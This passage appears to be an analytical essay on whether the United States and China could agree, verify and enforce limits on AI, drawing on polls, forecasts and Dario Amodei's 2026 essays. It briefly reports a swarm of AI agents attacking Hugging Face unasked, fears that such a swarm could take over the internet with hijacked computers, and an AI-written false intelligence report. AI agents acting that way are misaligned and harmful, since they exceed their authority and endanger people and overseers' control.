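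In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), Aditya Sinha quotes President Trump saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Sinha notes that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, such beliefs shrink the room for a deal more than anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a prize nobody can control is worthless. In the example, a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe outweighs even the tripled prize, and holding back is worthwhile for each state if there is just a 3 per cent chance that the other will do the same. So whether growing capability helps or hurts a treaty depends largely on how hard leaders think AI is to control.

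### Can states agree before the danger arrives?

Governments would have to feel this fear early enough to negotiate. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks they won't. He argues that institutions designed before advanced AI arrives are nearly bound to fail, partly because governments disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, he would have expected India to contest its place in the second tier and the European Union to protest that its members were split between tiers. Their muted response suggests to him that their diplomats had little idea what was at stake.

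Governments also change their minds faster than diplomats can finish a treaty. Leicht's example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal subject. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had struck the early compromises. They saw no reason to trust those compromises and almost let the law fail. Leicht expects international AI agreements to come out of crises instead, with leaders negotiating in a hurry about one narrow problem at a time.

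Leicht opens with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. He says that reasonable argument failed to stop a ruinous naval race for four years after the First World War, and that a deal became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. He is broadly right about the money, since Britain was deep in debt and Congress did not want to pay for the fleet that American admirals had planned. The delay was slightly shorter than he says, because the conference opened in November 1921, three years after the armistice.

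But the treaty supports his conclusion less well than he suggests. The United States had the industry to outbuild every other country, yet its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 large American warships, half of them still under construction. The treaty also capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers, which navies had barely begun to build, so it did limit a technology before it had matured. However, the signatories did not limit the number of cruisers and were soon competing to build them. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

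An agreement made in a crisis could still be hard to ratify and verify. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, expect a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into negotiating directly. In Liron Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris imagines 93 million people losing power for a month and two million dying. He calls a formal treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and says the technology to check confidently that China had stopped doesn't exist yet.

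Ruth gave a halt in training only about a 0.06 chance, mainly because she put the chance of agreement at 0.15. After a disaster like the one Harris describes, she might raise agreement to 0.6 and enforcement from 0.5 to 0.7, since frightened leaders are less tempted to cheat. With verification still at 0.75, her estimate would be 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.315, enough to justify seeking a halt that removed most of the danger. But if leaders signed within a week with no inspection system ready, verification might be only 0.3, which would lower her estimate to 0.126.

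Leicht wants people to prepare for a crisis by writing short, separable proposals that officials can use when it comes. Treaty advocates could likewise develop verification tools in advance. Neither would help if the first serious accident caused human extinction, the case Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most.

### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published his views on slowing AI several times during 2026, both before and after the danger seemed to grow. In January, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". If democracies slowed down, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a meaningful way to enforce a limit. He already took the risks seriously, but he said that much stronger action would need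 "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

In June Amodei warned that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models would not be the last such danger, and that biological risks might soon follow. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published in The Decoder, noted that he still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to separate itself from autocracies.

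By September he wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps towards pacing, by which he meant giving companies time to make their models safe without halting progress:

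- Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing at once.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

According to Sinha, the third step has four levels of its own, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

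Amodei names events that raised his estimate of the risk. He also came to think that extra time would be more useful. He wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of Ruth's rule, a successful agreement would now lower the chance of catastrophe by more than before.

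His estimate of feasibility moved much less, at least for an agreement with China. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He no longer considered slowing down equally hopeless, but the slowdown he had in mind starts among American companies, where evaluators can check compliance and courts can enforce it. His January objection was about countries that neither evaluators nor courts could reach. In the September essay, he names verification as a challenge for the third step but doesn't say how anyone would punish a violation.

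He could support talks with China without thinking them likely to succeed, because he would risk little by trying. His third step keeps the export controls, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States. If the talks fail, the United States still has its lead, so under Ruth's rule the threshold for trying is close to zero.

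The same precautions may make China less likely to agree. Sinha objects that Amodei asks the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. He adds that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. In January Amodei called the belief that AI must end in doom both false and "self-fulfilling". Someone in Beijing could also call his belief that China won't hold back self-fulfilling, if it leads Washington to adopt policies that convince China to race.

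### Washington and Beijing respond

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days, but Trump did not. He called fear of AI a "hoax", according to Sinha, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In China, the Communist Party-controlled *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

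As Grieco would have predicted, the *Global Times* attacked a plan that would have kept China behind. Its objection leaves open how China would respond to a more even offer. Trump, by contrast, rejected the premise that the danger is serious. Yudkowsky and Soares describe leaders who understand the threat, so his refusal isn't evidence of how such leaders would behave.

Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to their dialogue and incident channel anyway. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese account of the meeting, quoted in War on the Rocks, was vaguer about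 the dialogue but affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". That echoed a 2024 agreement in which both countries said that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions followed in November. Bessent described it to CNBC, but VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. In Shenzhen that month, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the understanding but wanted clear rules on which decisions must stay with people, because commanders under pressure could otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

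The September steps are confidence-building measures, meant to keep the two countries from stumbling into a war neither wants. In the spring of 2026, according to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started such a war while American forces were fighting Iran. A hotline can help then even if the governments distrust each other completely. It requires only that both prefer to avoid an accident, which is much less than an assurance game requires.

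The Cold War gives optimists some encouragement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added centres for exchanging notifications, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. The treaty banning nuclear tests above ground came less than two months after the hotline agreement, but negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the hotline can't explain much of that success.

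Supporters of a limit see the dialogue as a place to start. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to use the September talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research. IFP would also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) describes a longer path from voluntary pledges and independent evaluation to binding rules and eventually an international enforcement body. It suggests adding loss of control and self-improving AI to the agenda, which has so far concentrated on financial stability and criminal misuse.

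Sceptics can point to the same facts. The governments have not limited anything, one of their two main understandings is unwritten, and Trump has repeatedly said he won't slow down. The talks also fit Leicht's forecast that Washington would want only bilateral deal-making.

A hotline should not change either camp's mind much. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the two governments would accept a real limit if one of them pressed for it. She also thinks that governments willing to accept a limit would set up a hotline 90 per cent of the time, and unwilling ones 70 per cent of the time, because it requires so little of them. The hotline should then raise her estimate from 10 to 12.5 per cent. A written list of the military decisions that people must make, of the kind Liao wants, would be stronger evidence, since a government that meant to let machines decide would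 have a reason to refuse it.

Since the summit, fear has kept spreading among people who can't sign such a list. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Rodriguez wrote in December that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Voters and legislators could push a president towards restraint, and officials in Beijing who saw that happen would have reason to think the United States more likely to hold back, even if their own fear of AI had not changed.

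## How can an actor's belief about feasibility be measured?

A US senator who says that an AI treaty with China "can't be done" may be giving a forecast. He may also be bargaining, since a government that looks eager for a deal tends to get worse terms. Or he may want the United States to keep its lead, and find it easier to call a treaty impossible than to admit that he would vote against one. People who want a halt have a motive to overstate its feasibility, because it is hard to win support for something you say will probably fail. In the title of its case for an international slowdown, AI Frontiers said that the slowdown was ready whenever politicians were. The inspections may be ready, but persuading the politicians is one of the three steps that perceived feasibility covers.

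### Asking better questions

An interviewer can elicit someone's forecast of feasibility by naming a particular limit on AI and asking separately whether states could agree to it, verify compliance and enforce it. People who have thought about the problem usually worry about one step more than the others and can explain why, while someone who merely dislikes treaties is more likely to call every step hopeless.

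The interviewer should also ask for the odds of cooperation if Washington makes a serious attempt, and then for the odds if Beijing does too. The first answer is perceived feasibility from an American official's standpoint. If the second is much higher, the person mainly doubts China's willingness. If it is nearly the same, the person doubts that inspections or penalties would work.

It also helps to ask what evidence would change the actor's answer. A reply of "nothing" suggests a commitment more than a forecast, though sincere beliefs can also be stubborn. *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025) quotes an account in which years of consistent evidence did not change President George H. W. Bush's mind about the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, but the destruction of the Berlin Wall did.

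The odds an actor gives should also change with the size of the proposed limit. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours a dialogue about risks but objects to running it like an arms control negotiation, the approach the former Biden official Chris McGuire prefers. Someone who thinks small steps are feasible but a treaty isn't should give very different odds for the two. Odds that don't vary are equally suspect whether they come from a treaty advocate who is as confident about a worldwide halt as about a hotline or from a sceptic who rules out both.

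Finally, the interviewer can change who proposes the plan. Ghosn and Bayram describe an earlier experiment in which Americans liked a disarmament plan better when they thought it came from Reagan rather than Gorbachev. This may be sensible, since a rival presumably expects to gain from its own plan. But China is more likely to sign a plan it proposed, so the person's estimate of the chance of agreement should go up when the plan is presented as China's. If it goes down, the person is probably reporting how much they like the plan.

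### An invented interview

In a hypothetical interview, a senator's adviser named Laura first says that nobody can do an AI treaty with China. The interviewer then asks about a treaty that would require both countries to declare large training runs.

| Question | Laura's answer | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What are the odds if Washington makes a serious attempt? | Agreement 0.4, verification 0.2, enforcement 0.7 | 0.056 |
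| What if Beijing makes one too? | Agreement rises to 0.8 | 0.112 |
| With only Washington trying, what would change your mind? | Trials in which inspectors found most of the data centres hidden for the test would raise verification to 0.6 | 0.168 |
| What about a hotline for AI incidents? | Agreement 0.95, verification 0.9, enforcement 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Would you want the treaty if it were sure to work? | No, the United States would be giving up its lead | |

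Laura seems to have a real forecast. Her doubts centre on verification, she can name evidence that would reduce them, and she is far more hopeful about the hotline. But her last answer shows that the forecast isn't why she opposes the treaty, since successful trials would triple her estimate without changing her advice to the senator.

If she had given the hotline a one in ten chance, months after the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, "can't be done" would look more like an expression of hostility to China. These questions can't detect a careful liar, who could give plausible numbers for any position. They work best in private, with people who have no stake in a negotiation.

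### Polls mostly measure what people want

Pollsters have asked Americans a great deal about AI but very little about whether countries could limit it. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. These answers measure worry and priorities but not perceived feasibility, since someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may also be certain that China would never slow down.

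Polls about limits themselves mostly measure support:

- In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 per cent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The institute campaigns for such limits. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the sample, 2,000 adults whom the firm surveyed in autumn 2025.
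- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* made 1,007 likely voters choose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21, but preferred a temporary ban to no rules at all by 63 to 17.
- In an April 2026 survey that Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports, most voters preferred stricter rules even at some risk to the American lead.
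- University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did ask about a treaty, one banning lethal autonomous weapons. Majorities in both parties favoured it.

Support also depends on which alternatives the pollster offers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These views are compatible if China also slows down, or if the American lead is large enough that the United States can give up some of it. Asking respondents whether they expected China to slow down would have shown which of these they had in mind, if either.

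Americans don't share most analysts' view of which country is ahead in AI. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 per cent thought China was more advanced, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Forty-three per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. The report has no question about international agreements.

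### Three questions that come closer

One older survey, Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019), did ask about feasibility. Each of its 2,000 American adult respondents considered three of five AI governance problems and was asked "how likely is it that the U.S. and China can cooperate?" According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter with the results, respondents thought cooperation was most likely on making AI systems' values match human ones, with an average likelihood of 48 per cent. They thought it was least likely on preventing surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties, at 40 per cent.

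These figures are not estimates of f. The question named no limit, so one respondent could imagine scientists sharing research while another imagined a treaty with inspectors. It also mixed "how likely" with "can", so it is unclear whether respondents assumed anyone would try. And the survey came out seven years before the present talks.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked people whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The correlation between the answers was only −0.05, so an interviewer can't infer whether someone wants to cooperate from whether they want to compete, much less infer a forecast from either answer.

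In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned polling group, found that 74 per cent of Americans, including 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements limiting AI. This is a belief about what China would do, so the poll comes closer to measuring perceived feasibility than any poll on pauses. But Ruth could be in the 74 per cent. She wants inspections because she doesn't trust China, and she thinks they would probably work.

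Pew Research Center surveyed 3,576 adults in March 2023 about whether the U.S. and China can cooperate on several issues other than AI (*Most see little ability for the U.S. and China to cooperate*, 2023). On international conflicts, climate policy and infectious disease, more people said the countries couldn't cooperate than said they could. They were more hopeful about trade and student exchanges. Pollsters could easily ask the same question about specific limits on AI.

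Experts have given numerical estimates of the risk from AI, as AI researchers did in the 2023 survey that MIRI cites. No published survey seems to have asked experts how likely it is that states could agree on a limit, verify it and enforce it. Baker and his colleagues interviewed experts about verification, but mainly to find out which methods might work.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasting platforms discourage bargaining and wishful thinking because they score people on accuracy. In June 2026, 144 forecasters on Metaculus, one such platform, gave a 9 per cent chance that the United States and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Forecasters on another question gave a 23 per cent chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project by then.

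Like any treaty forecast, the 9 per cent depends partly on whether governments will try. Suppose an agreement could come only from a serious attempt. A forecaster who gives such an attempt a 15 per cent chance of happening must then give it a 60 per cent chance of producing an agreement, the figure Ruth and Daniel share, because 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. A forecaster who gives an attempt a 56 per cent chance must put its chance of producing an agreement at only about 16 per cent, which is Mark's figure. The same forecast could therefore come from someone who is optimistic about China but doubts that politicians will try, or from someone who is pessimistic about China but thinks politicians may try. It also doesn't measure whether anyone could verify or enforce what the governments signed.

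Small changes in wording matter as well:

| Metaculus question on a treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries are party to it, October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both countries are party to it, July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both countries have signed it | 35% | 58% | 70% |

The odds on Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) barely moved in nine months, as an earlier copy from Metaculus shows. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is about signing and has much higher odds. A country can sign a treaty that its legislature never ratifies, so some gap makes sense. Read literally, 40 per cent for the first question and 70 per cent for the second imply that a signed treaty would have only a four in seven chance of taking effect by 2040.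 It is at least as likely that different people answered the two questions, or that few noticed the difference. All these odds are higher than the 9 per cent partly because a treaty that merely monitors AI would count.

A better question would ask how likely cooperation is to succeed if governments attempt it. Metaculus already supports conditional questions. It once asked for the chance of a US-China AI treaty if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 11 forecasters said 1 per cent. A similar question could ask for the chance of a verified compute threshold if both governments opened formal negotiations on one. The forecast would probably overstate feasibility somewhat, since governments tend to open negotiations when they already expect them to succeed.

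### Are people too pessimistic about others?

Governments that are too pessimistic about each other may race when they would all rather hold back. Nobody has measured whether governments are too pessimistic. The closest measurement comes from a survey of ordinary people about climate change, which the economist Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024. It covered nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries that together produce 96 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

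Interviewers asked each person whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69 per cent said yes. They then asked how many out of 100 other people in the same country would say yes, and the average guess was 43. In all 125 countries the average guess was below the true figure, and 81 per cent of people guessed too low. People sometimes overstate their generosity in surveys, but in a separate American sample, those who said yes also gave 43 per cent more real money to a climate charity.

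People were 0.46 percentage points more likely to be willing to contribute for each additional percentage point of their compatriots they thought would contribute. If this relationship is causal, correcting the 26-point underestimate would raise willingness by about 12 points. The survey can't show that it is causal, because generous people may just assume that others are generous too.

The climate survey does not show that Washington underestimates Beijing by a similar amount. Andre and colleagues could check respondents' guesses by asking the people concerned, but a government has reasons to misstate what it would accept, and its answer may depend on a few leaders who can change their minds or lose office. The climate respondents were also guessing about their compatriots, not about a rival state. If a neighbour secretly keeps his 1 per cent, the others lose very little, whereas a state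 that cheats on an AI limit might gain a decisive advantage. Caution about a rival government can therefore be reasonable even when its citizens are more cooperative than foreigners suppose.

Researchers could ask Americans and Chinese whether they would accept a shared limit on AI, and have each group guess the other's answers. Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that they planned to survey Chinese respondents about cooperation.

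### Does hostile language make cooperation harder?

After Amodei called for a slower pace, The Straits Times published *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter from Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser. Falcucci complains that Amodei asked for cooperation with China while calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He says a study has shown that negative descriptions of an adversary increase public resistance to cooperating against common threats. He doesn't name the study, but his description fits the experiment by Ghosn and Bayram.

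Ghosn and Bayram recruited 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov in late 2018. Participants read that military and intelligence chiefs thought the United States needed Iran's help to defeat ISIS in Syria, and that an invented senator, John Ramsey, now agreed. Some participants read that Ramsey had earlier said the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. Others read that he had called Iran's rulers a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and compared any agreement with them to one with the devil. The researchers also varied whether Ramsey was a Republican or a Democrat.

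When Ramsey was a Republican, his use of the dehumanising language lowered average support for cooperating from 2.85 to 2.45 on a four-point scale. The estimated chance that a participant would strongly support cooperation fell from 20 per cent to 9 per cent. When Ramsey was a Democrat and used the same language, the chance was 13 per cent.

The experiment supports Falcucci's complaint less than he implies. "Authoritarian" is a much milder word than "cult", and Ramsey opposed cooperation in both versions, so the result shows what dehumanising an adversary adds to the effect of ordinary hostility. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* is closer to Amodei's case. In that experiment, stories portraying China as a threat made Americans more supportive of hawkish policy towards it.

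Both experiments measured policy preferences. Ghosn and Bayram think dehumanising language works both by making people distrust the adversary and by making cooperation feel immoral. If distrust is the reason, the senator's words lowered perceived feasibility, but if people came to think a deal with Iran was wrong, their estimate of its chances might not have changed. Asking participants how likely Iran was to keep the deal would have helped to separate these explanations.

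Falcucci admits that the study covers the public, not the leaders who make decisions. Ghosn and Bayram expect the effect to be weaker on leaders, who have better information. But a US president needs two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and senators answer to voters. Harsh language about China could therefore make a treaty less likely to pass even if the president's opinion of China stayed the same. Falcucci would prefer Amodei to emphasise what both countries stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did in Cold War arms talks. That might work better, but neither experiment tested it.
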